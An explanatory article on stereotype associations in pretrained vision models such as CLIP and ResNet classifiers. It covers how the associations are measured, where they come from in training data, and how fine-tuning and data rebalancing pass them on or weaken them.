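# Correcting stereotypes in pretrained vision models by further training

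## What a learned stereotype is and how it is measured

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has been trained on a large general collection of images, usually gathered from the web, and that other people reuse as it is or train further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, deliberately chosen dataset. During pretraining, a model learns to recognise objects, scenes and people, but it also learns unintended associations, for example that nurses are women and surgeons are men. A stereotype association is a learned link between a social group and a trait, role or object that the image does not justify. Repeating the pretraining on better data is expensive, so much research tries to weaken these links afterwards, often by fine-tuning on counter-examples (images that break the stereotype, such as a picture of a male nurse).

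*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs balanced across demographic groups. Each model ranked the faces by their closeness to the phrase "Photo of a nurse". Women made up between 90 and 99 of the 100 closest faces, depending on the model. A cropped face holds no evidence about whether the person works as a nurse, so the ranking must come from the model. For ambulance drivers, all four models placed 88 to 95 men in the top 100. For dermatologists the models differed, with 78 and 81 men in two of them and 24 and 13 in the other two. Some associations are therefore common to the whole family of models, while others are specific to one model.

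The same link can make a model mistake a male nurse for a doctor. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested four AI assistants on pictures of people who could plausibly have either of two occupations, one male-dominated and one female-dominated. When asked which occupation the person had, all four chose the male-dominated one more often for men than for women. For example, they tended to identify a person wearing a headset as a system administrator if male and a receptionist if female.

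### Four kinds of model

An image classifier trains on labeled pictures so that it can label new ones. A stereotype shows up as a label that the classifier wrongly gives to one group more often than to another.

A CLIP-style model, named after the model OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of several candidate captions and converting the similarities into probabilities. The model can also search for images by comparing the embedding of a text query with those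 of many pictures. A stereotype in such a model is a difference in distance between embeddings. For example, the embedding of "nurse" lies closer to those of pictures of women than to those of pictures of men.

A vision-language assistant combines a language model with an image encoder and is trained to answer questions about pictures, so its stereotypes appear in the text it writes. Image generators typically learn to remove noise that developers have added to captioned pictures. They can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a prompt, and their stereotypes appear in the people they draw. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Qwen-Image drew a woman every time for "nurse" and a man at least 99% of the time for "surgeon".

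These families share components. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* that the assistant LLaVA and the generator Stable Diffusion both build on CLIP, so an association in CLIP's embeddings can carry over to other systems.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four newer, openly available assistants on more than 800 generated pictures of workers with hidden or missing faces. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe the scene. When asked "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", all four mostly answered male, even for hairdressers (88 to 97% male, in an occupation that is 92% female in the United States). For nurses, the share of male answers ranged from 33 to 58% across the models.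 These assistants therefore have a general tendency to answer "male" in addition to occupational stereotypes, and the two sometimes conflict. A correction that pushed answers about hairdressers towards men would make these assistants worse.

### Where the associations come from

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with accompanying text, and developers have used it to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Hamidieh and colleagues selected the 18,742 captions in it that contain the word "nurse" and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of these captions and male in 74% of the equivalent captions for "CEO".

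Few captions contain pronouns, though, and text alone gives little information about who is in the picture. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, therefore labelled the people in the images. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people, and the researchers discarded those too small to judge, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. For gender, they had three vision-language models label a sample of three million boxes, kept 100,000 examples on which the models mostly agreed, and trained a classifier on these to sort every box into "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The classifier was 97% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind, and 95% and 90% accurate on two outside datasets. They built a similar classifier for perceived race and ethnicity, and two people checked 648 images by hand.

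Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. Only 17% of the images show both, so a caption usually describes people of one gender, which makes gendered associations easy to learn. The audit also searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the dataset as a whole, the matching images showed men 57% more often, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

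In the audit, Girrbach and colleagues also compared these counts with associations in models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they computed the share of women in the images captioned with that word. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on the collection placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit predicting this difference from the share of women explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used for the comparison. The figure was 63 to 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The data on race were too sparse to draw a conclusion.

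That number is an R², which measures how well the data predict the direction and size of each word's lean. It does not mean that balanced captions would remove two thirds of each stereotype, and the study did not train a model on rebalanced data to test this. The measurement may also be partly circular. The hand check found that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden, and a classifier that labels people in scrubs as female would inflate the match between data and model. Still, a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84 over two thousand words is hard to explain unless much of the lean comes from simple co-occurrence.

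To test whether model size and the amount of data also matter, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared six models with the same training objective. The models differ in encoder size, number of training pairs (400 million or 2 billion) and source of the pairs (OpenAI's private collection for CLIP, LAION for OpenCLIP). Each model matched pictures of people to crime-related or non-human descriptions. The pictures came from two sets, FairFace and PATA, the second of which shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The bias score is the relative gap between groups. For example, if 12% of one group and 8% of another receive a criminal label, the score is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5.

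| Model | Training pairs | Gender gap, FairFace | Gender gap, PATA | Race gap, FairFace | Race gap, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million, private | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP, large | 400 million, private | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million, LAION | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million, LAION | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
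| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion, LAION | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion, LAION | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger encoder had a much smaller gender gap in CLIP, but a larger one in three of the four OpenCLIP comparisons. Training on five times as much LAION data increased the gender and race gaps in three of four comparisons each. When both models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, OpenCLIP had a larger gender gap than CLIP in three of four cases and a smaller race gap in three of four.

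Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the data source is the main driver, but their evidence for that ranking is weaker than the title suggests. The abstract and the results section contradict each other on which source gives the larger gender gap, and CLIP and OpenCLIP are separate projects that may differ in more than their data. The relative gap is also unstable when the label is rare, and the large OpenCLIP models gave a criminal label to only 3% of the FairFace portraits, roughly 330 pictures across seven racial groups. The table does support the conclusion that neither more parameters nor more data reliably shrinks these gaps.

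*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that training data matters, from a larger comparison. It reports 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP-style models, which were trained on 26 datasets. In a regression over all 3,406 results, the family of training data predicted the strength of the associations, while architecture, parameter count and number of training pairs had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality scored highest. Models trained on datasets such as CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word, scored lowest. Most of the tests concern how pleasant a group seems, so the result applies to occupations only by analogy. The finding on size is compatible with the table above, since size effects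 that are positive in one family and negative in another can cancel in an average.

### Three things called bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different faults, and much confusion about whether a correction worked comes from mixing them.

In classifiers, the stereotype association described so far is often a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction on the training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, if most nurses in the training set are women, long hair helps to predict "nurse".

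Unequal accuracy means that a model performs worse for some groups than for others. *VisoGender* (Hall and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could match a pronoun to the right person in a picture and found that accuracy differed by perceived gender. When a man and a woman appeared together, performance was close to chance. High accuracy does not rule out stereotyping. The assistants in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) all matched human judgements of perceived gender more than 94% of the time, but an assistant that recognises a man correctly can still label him as the doctor because he is a man.

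Under-representation in results means that a group is scarce among the pictures a system returns or draws, compared with some reference. (The term can also mean that a group is scarce in the training data, which is a possible cause of unequal accuracy.) It is the easiest fault to fix without changing the model. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reorders the candidates in a recruiter's search so that each stretch of the list approaches a desired mix of genders, without changing the underlying scores. Reordering the nurse search this way would put men on the first page but leave the link between "nurse" and women intact.

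Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found evidence that balancing the training data affects these faults differently. They trained more than 150 CLIP-style models and switched between original and gender-balanced data partway through. One fault they measured, a fault of representation, was the tendency to prefer "man" over "woman" for ordinary pictures that give no reason for either. This tendency depended on which data came last, even when the balanced data filled only the final tenth of training. The link between gender and occupation changed slowly, in proportion to the total time on balanced data, whether that time came early or late. Balancing the data for a further list of related words, such as "briefcase" and "computer", reduced the preference for one gender but strengthened the link between gender and occupation.

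### The measures, on one example

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of nurses and 900 of people in other jobs, and half of the people in each group are women. A classifier labels 100 of the photographs "nurse", and 80 of those show women.

| Group | Photographs | Labelled "nurse" | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Men, nurses | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Women, other jobs | 450 | 35 | 92.2% |
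| Men, other jobs | 450 | 2 | 99.6% |

Skew, which Geyik and colleagues introduced for ranked lists, is the natural logarithm of a group's share among the selections divided by its share in a reference set:

skew = ln(share among selections / share in reference)

Women are 50% of the true nurses and 80% of the predicted ones, so their skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. For men it is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A skew of zero means the predicted and true shares are equal. Doubling and halving a share give skews of the same size with opposite signs. The men's skew is larger in size because their share fell by more than half, while the women's share less than doubled.

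That asymmetry matters when a paper reports only the largest skew over all groups. Against a 50% reference, the largest possible value is ln 2, or 0.69. In the FairFace search, the skew for women is 0.59 if 90 of 100 results are women and 0.68 if 99 are. The corresponding values for men differ much more, at −1.61 and −3.91. If no men appear, the logarithm is undefined and the researcher has to modify the formula.

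Skew also depends on the reference. Geyik and colleagues leave open whether the desired shares come from a population, a law or a voluntary commitment. About 87% of nurses in the United States are women, according to labour statistics cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues. Against that reference, the same classifier has a skew of −0.09 for women, a slight under-representation. Skew does not measure correctness either. If a classifier labelled 50 women and 50 men from other jobs as nurses, it would have zero skew against an equal reference, even though every label would be wrong.

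The false positive rate difference is how much more often the model wrongly gives a label to one group than to another. Here the classifier labels 35 of 450 women in other jobs as nurses (7.78%) and 2 of 450 men in other jobs (0.44%), a difference of 7.3 percentage points. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses this measure for attributes such as earrings and bags under the eyes. The measure does not count the 32 male nurses whom the classifier missed. It also depends on the cut-off for assigning a label, since a model that never assigns the label "nurse" has a difference of zero. Wang and Russakovsky deal with this by setting the cut-off so that the share of images that receive a label equals the share to which it truly applies.

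Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group for which it does worst. A group is usually a combination of a label and a sensitive attribute (the group property at issue, such as perceived gender, race or age). In the example, worst-group accuracy is 36%, for male nurses, although the classifier is right on 92.6% of all the photographs. Of the measures, this one comes closest to the harm in the opening case. However, it depends on the smallest part of the test set, where estimates are least certain. With 50 male nurses, each photograph changes the result by two percentage points. The measure also covers only the groups that were listed, so if race is left out, it can miss that a correction for gender has strengthened an association with race.

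### Association tests on embeddings

The measures above need outputs. An embedding association test works on the embeddings directly, which makes it convenient for CLIP-style models and for image encoders without a fixed list of labels. It takes two sets of targets, X and Y, say pictures of women and pictures of men, and two sets of attributes, A and B, say phrases about nursing and phrases about surgery. For each picture w it computes

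s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The test score is then

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that pictures of women lie relatively closer to nursing. Like effect sizes in psychology, the field the test comes from, d is measured in standard deviations. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) describes the 15 ready-made tests that come with the image version later studies use most. Hamidieh and colleagues use a simpler variant that compares one group with everybody else on a single caption.

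A modest d can have large effects in a search. Suppose a pool contains 100,000 faces, half of them women, and similarity to "nurse" follows a bell curve of the same width for both genders, with the women's average half a standard deviation higher. The two curves mostly overlap, but about 85 of the 100 highest-scoring faces would be women, because a small shift in the average changes the gender ratio most at the high end of the curve. With a shift of a full standard deviation, about 97 would be women. The nurse search could therefore reflect a moderate shift in the embeddings, and a correction that halves d may change the first page of results much less than the halving suggests.

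The test can also produce false positives. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports significant bias on some of the image tests for a network with random weights, which had seen no images and so could not have learned a stereotype. The paper treats its results for combined groups, such as race with gender, as probable false positives. Comparison with an untrained network is an easy safeguard. A score on embeddings also may not predict a system's behaviour. Wang and Russakovsky note that studies of language models found little correlation between the bias of word embeddings and the bias of the systems that used them.

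### The dependence on the question and on the labels

For assistants, the measured bias can depend on the question asked. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 real photographs to make ten matched versions of each, called counterfactual images, that differ in apparent race and gender. They asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between versions. The models tended to choose the men when asked who earns more and the women when asked whom one would feel safer approaching. Averaging the two questions could give a score near zero even for a model whose answers depend strongly on gender in both.

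All of these measures except purely visual inspection require a person or program to label each person's group. The labels record how a person looks to an observer, and gender labels nearly always allow only two values. The sources of these labels can be crude. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's datasets, "woman" means "not male", while in another it means that the caption contains a gendered word. They note that the binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. Hall and colleagues expect models to do even worse for transgender and non-binary people, who are largely missing from their test set.

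Race labels are less reliable. In the LAION-400M audit, chance-corrected agreement between the classifier and the human annotators was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the two annotators was 0.65. Better software would not help much, since the annotators themselves disagree. A small change in a race gap after fine-tuning may fall within that disagreement.

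## How a small fine-tuning set passes on or overwrites a pretrained stereotype

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task on only a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. A stereotype in the pretrained model may persist, because the fine-tuned model builds on the pretrained features. Or the new examples may overwrite it, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new data, regardless of what the weights encoded before.

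OpenAI made the first prediction in a March 2021 article, two months after announcing CLIP. The article presented the findings of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which examined CLIP's neurons, the small computing units inside the network. Many respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI thought such associations would probably remain in a system "whether fine-tuned or used zero-shot" (without further training), but the article reported no fine-tuning experiment.

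The second prediction has some support from research on language models. In studies that Wang and Russakovsky review, the fine-tuning data affected the final system's bias more than the pretraining data did. In their own experiments, they tested both predictions on image classifiers.

### When a fine-tuned model inherits the bias

Wang and Russakovsky trained their own set of pretrained models to differ mainly in how strongly they relied on gender. All used ResNet50, a 50-layer image network from 2016. A "Gendered" model learned to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs with labels for gender and 39 other attributes. Three control models learned to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces instead. The researchers then fine-tuned every layer of all four models on each of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures per attribute, and compared how much each model's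 false positive rate differed between women and men.

For seven of the 11 attributes, the Gendered model was no more biased than the most biased control. It was more biased than that control for the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes (which CelebA calls "Eyebags").

The Gendered model had learned features that separate men from women, but it had not learned to associate bags under the eyes with men. Those features became useful once the fine-tuning data linked the attribute to one gender. The experiment therefore tests how readily a model picks up a stereotype from new data, which is slightly different from testing whether an existing stereotype survives.

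Three factors distinguished the attributes that inherited bias from those that did not. One is the correlation level, the share of women among the pictures that have the attribute:

correlation level = women with the attribute / (women with the attribute + men with the attribute)

In a set with equal numbers of men and women, a level of 50% means no link with gender, 80% means a strong link with women, and 20% means an equally strong link with men.

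Another factor is salience, or how easy the attribute is to learn compared with gender. To measure it for eyeglasses, for example, the researchers trained a model on pictures in which glasses and gender always coincided, so the model could use either cue to solve the task. They then tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations to see which cue it relied on, and repeated the procedure with the pairing reversed. Eyeglasses were very salient, and a slightly open mouth was much less so.

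The researchers then ran a regression on 22 observations, covering each attribute at its natural correlation level and at 80%. The Gendered model added more bias when the correlation was stronger (coefficient 2.19, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (1.30, 0.27 to 2.34). Both intervals exclude zero but are wide, so the direction of each effect is much more certain than its size.

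The third factor is the number of fine-tuning pictures, which the researchers varied from 16 to the full 130,000. The gap between the Gendered model and a control closed at about 512 pictures for Earrings, but at about 4,096 for Eyebags, which is less salient and more strongly correlated with gender. A network trained from scratch was fairer than either model, but less accurate until it had the full dataset.

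More data did not always help. In an appendix, Wang and Russakovsky repeated the comparison on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They used the half of the pictures in which the objects best predicted the person's gender, and the gap between the gendered and control models grew when the fine-tuning set increased from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures. They attribute this to a skew so strong that relying on gender kept helping the models. A larger set with the same skew gives a model more evidence for the stereotype as well as for the correct cues.

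### Changing the mix of pictures

In the more useful half of their study, Wang and Russakovsky tested whether a developer can keep an accurate pretrained model and correct its bias through the fine-tuning set. They compared five starting points: an untrained network, one trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, one trained to recognise places, and two (MoCo and SimCLR) trained without labels. They fixed the test set's correlation level at 20% or 80% and varied the fine-tuning set's level from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

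They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen picture with the attribute higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the false positive rate, AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

For Eyebags, MoCo had the highest accuracy of the five models and also the largest bias. When women made up 20% of the people with the attribute, its false positive rate difference was −0.46, so it wrongly gave the label to men far more often than to women. To change the mix, the researchers either replaced some pictures, keeping the total at 1,024, or kept the same pictures and gave the rarer combinations more weight in training.

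| Women's share of pictures with Eyebags | AUC, new pictures | False positive rate difference, new pictures | AUC, reweighting | False positive rate difference, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test set) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

With new pictures, a shift of ten percentage points cut the gap by about 40% without visibly lowering accuracy. A shift of twenty points nearly closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Part of that drop may come from the test set, where 80% of the people with Eyebags are men, so a classifier scores worse when it stops using gender as a clue. The drop might be smaller on a balanced test set.

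Reweighting can raise women's share of the pictures with Eyebags without new pictures. To go from 20% to 30%, each picture of a woman has to count about 1.7 times as much as one of a man, and about 2.7 times as much for a 40% share. Reweighting closed less of the gap than adding new pictures of women with Eyebags, probably because it repeats the same few women, while new pictures also show how the attribute varies among women. Developers who cannot collect such pictures could generate them.

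These results show that a good mix exists, but a developer would still have to find it. The best setting differed between attributes, and with only 128 pictures the mix had to change more to reduce the gap. To compare settings, the developer would need a separate set of pictures with gender labels.

COCO provides similar but weaker evidence. With 5,000 fine-tuning pictures, the model pretrained on places recognised chairs better than MoCo (an AUC of 0.84 against 0.81) but had a larger gap (−0.024 against −0.015). Raising the women's share of the chair pictures from 20% to 40% kept its AUC at 0.84 and reduced its gap to −0.002. Even before this change, the gaps were about a twentieth the size of the one for Eyebags, and Wang and Russakovsky describe the trends on COCO as less clear.

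They also tested the approach on the under-representation of household objects from poorer regions, using 15 kinds of object from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. The fine-tuning set had 128 pictures, 90% from COCO, whose pictures are mostly from richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street. A model pretrained on ImageNet put the right object among its five best guesses 8.4% of the time, while a model pretrained on GeoDE, a more diverse dataset, did so 13.1% of the time. When the researchers doubled the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%.

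So adding a few relevant pictures to the fine-tuning set helped more than using a better pretraining set. But only the ImageNet model was fine-tuned on the extra pictures, and the GeoDE model might have improved with them too. Even after the correction, the right object was missing from the model's top five guesses almost 80% of the time.

Wang and Russakovsky advise developers to choose the pretrained model that performs best and correct its bias through the fine-tuning data. Developers who do this will often start from a more biased model, because accuracy and bias tend to go together. Among the 131 CLIP-style models that Ghate and colleagues examined, the strength of social associations often correlated with performance on other tasks, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.8.

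Wang and Russakovsky's results all come from ResNet50, a small and fairly old network by 2023 standards, and from correlations they set by hand for one attribute at a time. They leave larger models to later work and warn that other kinds of bias, such as stereotypical representations, will probably transfer differently. There is good reason to take this warning seriously. Bags under the eyes are visible, so a classifier that stops relying on gender can use them instead. But a cropped face contains no correct cue for "nurse", so a model that ranks faces for that word can only learn to score them all the same.

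### Associations that the new data never contradicts

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning on data that does not contain it, and sometimes on data they had balanced against it.

Their simplest argument concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. Let x be the list of features, w the weights, y the correct label (0 or 1) and σ the function that turns a score into a probability. For each picture, the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

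(σ(w·x) − y) x

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the change is always a multiple of the picture's features. If one feature stands for "a man is present" and equals zero in every fine-tuning picture, its weight never changes, however long the training lasts. More generally, if there are fewer pictures than features, some directions in the feature space are at right angles to every picture's feature vector, and the classifier keeps its old sensitivity along those directions.

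An experiment with dogs and cats showed the same pattern in deep networks, which are not linear. Salman and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The network was still more likely to classify a picture as "dog" when it included a person, whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or all of them.

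Adding data that contradicts the association can remove it, but the outcome depends on which layers can change. The researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet before pretraining. After fine-tuning, they measured how often adding the square made the network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly without it. They then put the square on random fine-tuning pictures from all classes, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the extra sensitivity to the square when all layers could change, but some remained when all layers except the last were frozen.

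The likely reason is that a frozen network passes the same features to its last layer as before. If one feature responds both to dogs and to yellow squares, the last layer can use it or ignore it, but cannot separate the two. Retraining the earlier layers can split the feature. (Retraining only the last layer can still work against a spurious correlation when balanced data is plentiful.)

Wang and Russakovsky, who trained all layers, say the two studies probably reached different conclusions because of freezing. Freezing explains the yellow square result, but not an experiment on age that Salman and colleagues report in full only in their appendix. They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA pictures in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 different faces, with 2,500 in each combination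 of age and gender. Even with all layers free to change, the fine-tuned network was more sensitive to gender than one with balanced pretraining. The fine-tuning set was more than twice as large as the one that closed the gap for Eyebags.

Two differences between the studies may explain this. In the age experiment, pretraining and fine-tuning had the same task, so the network had already learned a link between age and gender before fine-tuning, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's Gendered model started only with features for gender. Signs of age also look different in men and women, which is why Wang and Russakovsky excluded "Young" from their 11 attributes. The age experiment more closely resembles the case of an occupational stereotype, where the pretrained model has also already learned the unwanted link.

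Biases that nobody planted deliberately can also persist through fine-tuning. In ImageNet, a round yellow shape is a strong clue for the class "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles and no tennis balls, and then pasted round yellow shapes onto the test pictures. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards a few classes, while those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch hardly changed.

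Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer type of network and a different case, in which the new data still supports the unwanted cue. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, and its attention heads determine how much each patch contributes to the next step. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, one of the 144 heads concentrated on text in the corner of the picture, such as a hospital label, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned all layers on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of the 123. They explain that hospitals differ in both their labels and their rates of disease, so reading the label helps to predict the diagnosis and fine-tuning does not discourage it.

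The study is small and does not concern stereotypes, and the effect on diagnoses is uncertain. Switching the head off in another fine-tuned model changed 5% of the predictions, and predictions changed no more often for the affected X-rays than for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other heads carry the same information. It is also possible that the classifier makes little use of that information.

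Together, these experiments suggest that a fine-tuning set must include male nurses, and probably also women in other jobs, to weaken a model's link between nurses and women. A set with no nurses would leave the link in place, and a set from a hospital where nearly all nurses are women would reinforce it.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to larger models

Most developers fine-tune a model for a task without trying to correct its stereotypes. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared the associations of six models before and after this kind of training. They fine-tuned each model to recognise objects, once on COCO and once on Open Images, a much larger and noisier collection.

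Their "bias transfer score" uses the average similarity between two sets of pictures, for example surfboards alone and surfboards with a man. The researchers computed this similarity for a number of pairs before and after fine-tuning, and the score is the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the order of the pairs stayed the same, and a score near 0 means that the old order does not predict the new one. They also ran an association test to check whether cars lie closer to men and fashion items closer to women than the reverse.

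| Model | Pretraining pictures | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images | Car–man association before | After Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 million, labelled | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 | 1 million, labelled | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR | 1 million, without labels | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| MoCo | 1 million, without labels | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
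| BiT | 20 million, labelled | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 400 million, captioned | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

BiT and CLIP, the two models with the most pretraining data, had the strongest associations both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the association in BiT and weakened it moderately in CLIP. ResNet50 and SimCLR had no significant association beforehand and acquired one from Open Images. In a second test, with surfboards in place of cars, the association again rose in BiT (from 0.74 to 1.04) and fell in CLIP (from 1.03 to 0.58), while the four smaller models ended with no stereotypical association. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on the model and the object.

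Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models with large-scale pretraining retain their biases the most. The association tests support this better than the transfer scores do, since ResNet50 and CLIP have the same transfer score on COCO. The transfer score also does not isolate gender, since it can be high simply because pictures of cars still resemble other pictures of cars. Before BiT was fine-tuned on COCO, its representations of cars alone were more similar to those of cars with men than to those of cars with women. After fine-tuning, the two similarities were about equal, yet the model's transfer score was about 0.8.

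Five of the six models had a lower transfer score on Open Images than on COCO. The researchers take this to mean that a larger fine-tuning set replaces more of the old associations with its own. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's finding on the number of pictures, and it means that the content of the new set matters more as the set grows.

### Balancing data for CLIP-style models

CLIP-style models are harder to correct than a classifier for one attribute, because users can query them with any words they like. A developer training such a classifier can balance the data for that attribute alone. For CLIP-style models, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to balance web data for a list of occupations at once.

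Their method gives every image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1 and then keeps the pair with that probability. Let s be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, π the desired share of women, and y equal to 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The weights have to satisfy two conditions as closely as possible:

average of q(s − π) = 0

average of q(s − π)y = 0

The first condition sets the overall share of women, and the second sets their share within each occupation. Suppose π is 0.5 and the data contains 80 pictures of female nurses and 20 of male nurses. With equal weights, the women contribute 80 × 0.5 = 40 to the second sum and the men contribute 20 × (−0.5) = −10. Giving the women's pictures a weight of 0.25 reduces their contribution to 10, so the two cancel. Across the whole dataset, the method could satisfy both conditions while keeping 90% of the pairs.

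As the previous section described, balancing the data late in training quickly corrected the general preference for "man" but weakened the link between gender and occupation only slowly. This is more discouraging for small fine-tuning sets because even the shortest balanced phase, a tenth of the billion pairs each model saw, contained about 100 million. The researchers recommend balancing the data from the start, because fine-tuning is less effective against associations than against general preferences.

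Changing the mix of about a thousand pictures nearly closed the Eyebags gap, but those pictures all served the one label being tested. In balanced web data, any one occupation appears in a tiny fraction of the pairs, so each association receives little correction per step. A small set that concentrates on a few occupations might work faster for those occupations, but the experiment did not test this.

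Balancing the data from the start also reduces bias without removing it. The researchers trained two versions of SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. They showed each model pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The bias score is the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that gap was largest. Balancing lowered the score from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace (another collection of faces), and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP, which shows people in everyday settings. For the worst occupation on FairFace, the balanced model therefore still chose the same gender in about 65% of the pairs.

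Balancing had mixed effects on general ability. It made the CLIP models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced both effects to the removed image-caption pairs, which often showed people. Standard classification tests such as ImageNet contain few people, while more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common test for matching captions, show them. In the SigLIP models, which used better-filtered data, balancing slightly improved both abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, for example, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Balancing also had no significant effect on how well the CLIP models could tell men from women, so a loss of that ability does not explain their reduced bias.

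### Newer tests with a language model attached

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more biased CLIP encoder leads to a more biased assistant. They took ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze both models and trained only a small two-layer network between them, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions and instructions.

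Across 28 combinations of bias measures, tasks and attributes, the encoder's bias had no statistically significant correlation with the assistant's. The strongest rank correlation, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the assistant. An encoder that worked better for one group did not reliably produce an assistant that worked better for the same group.

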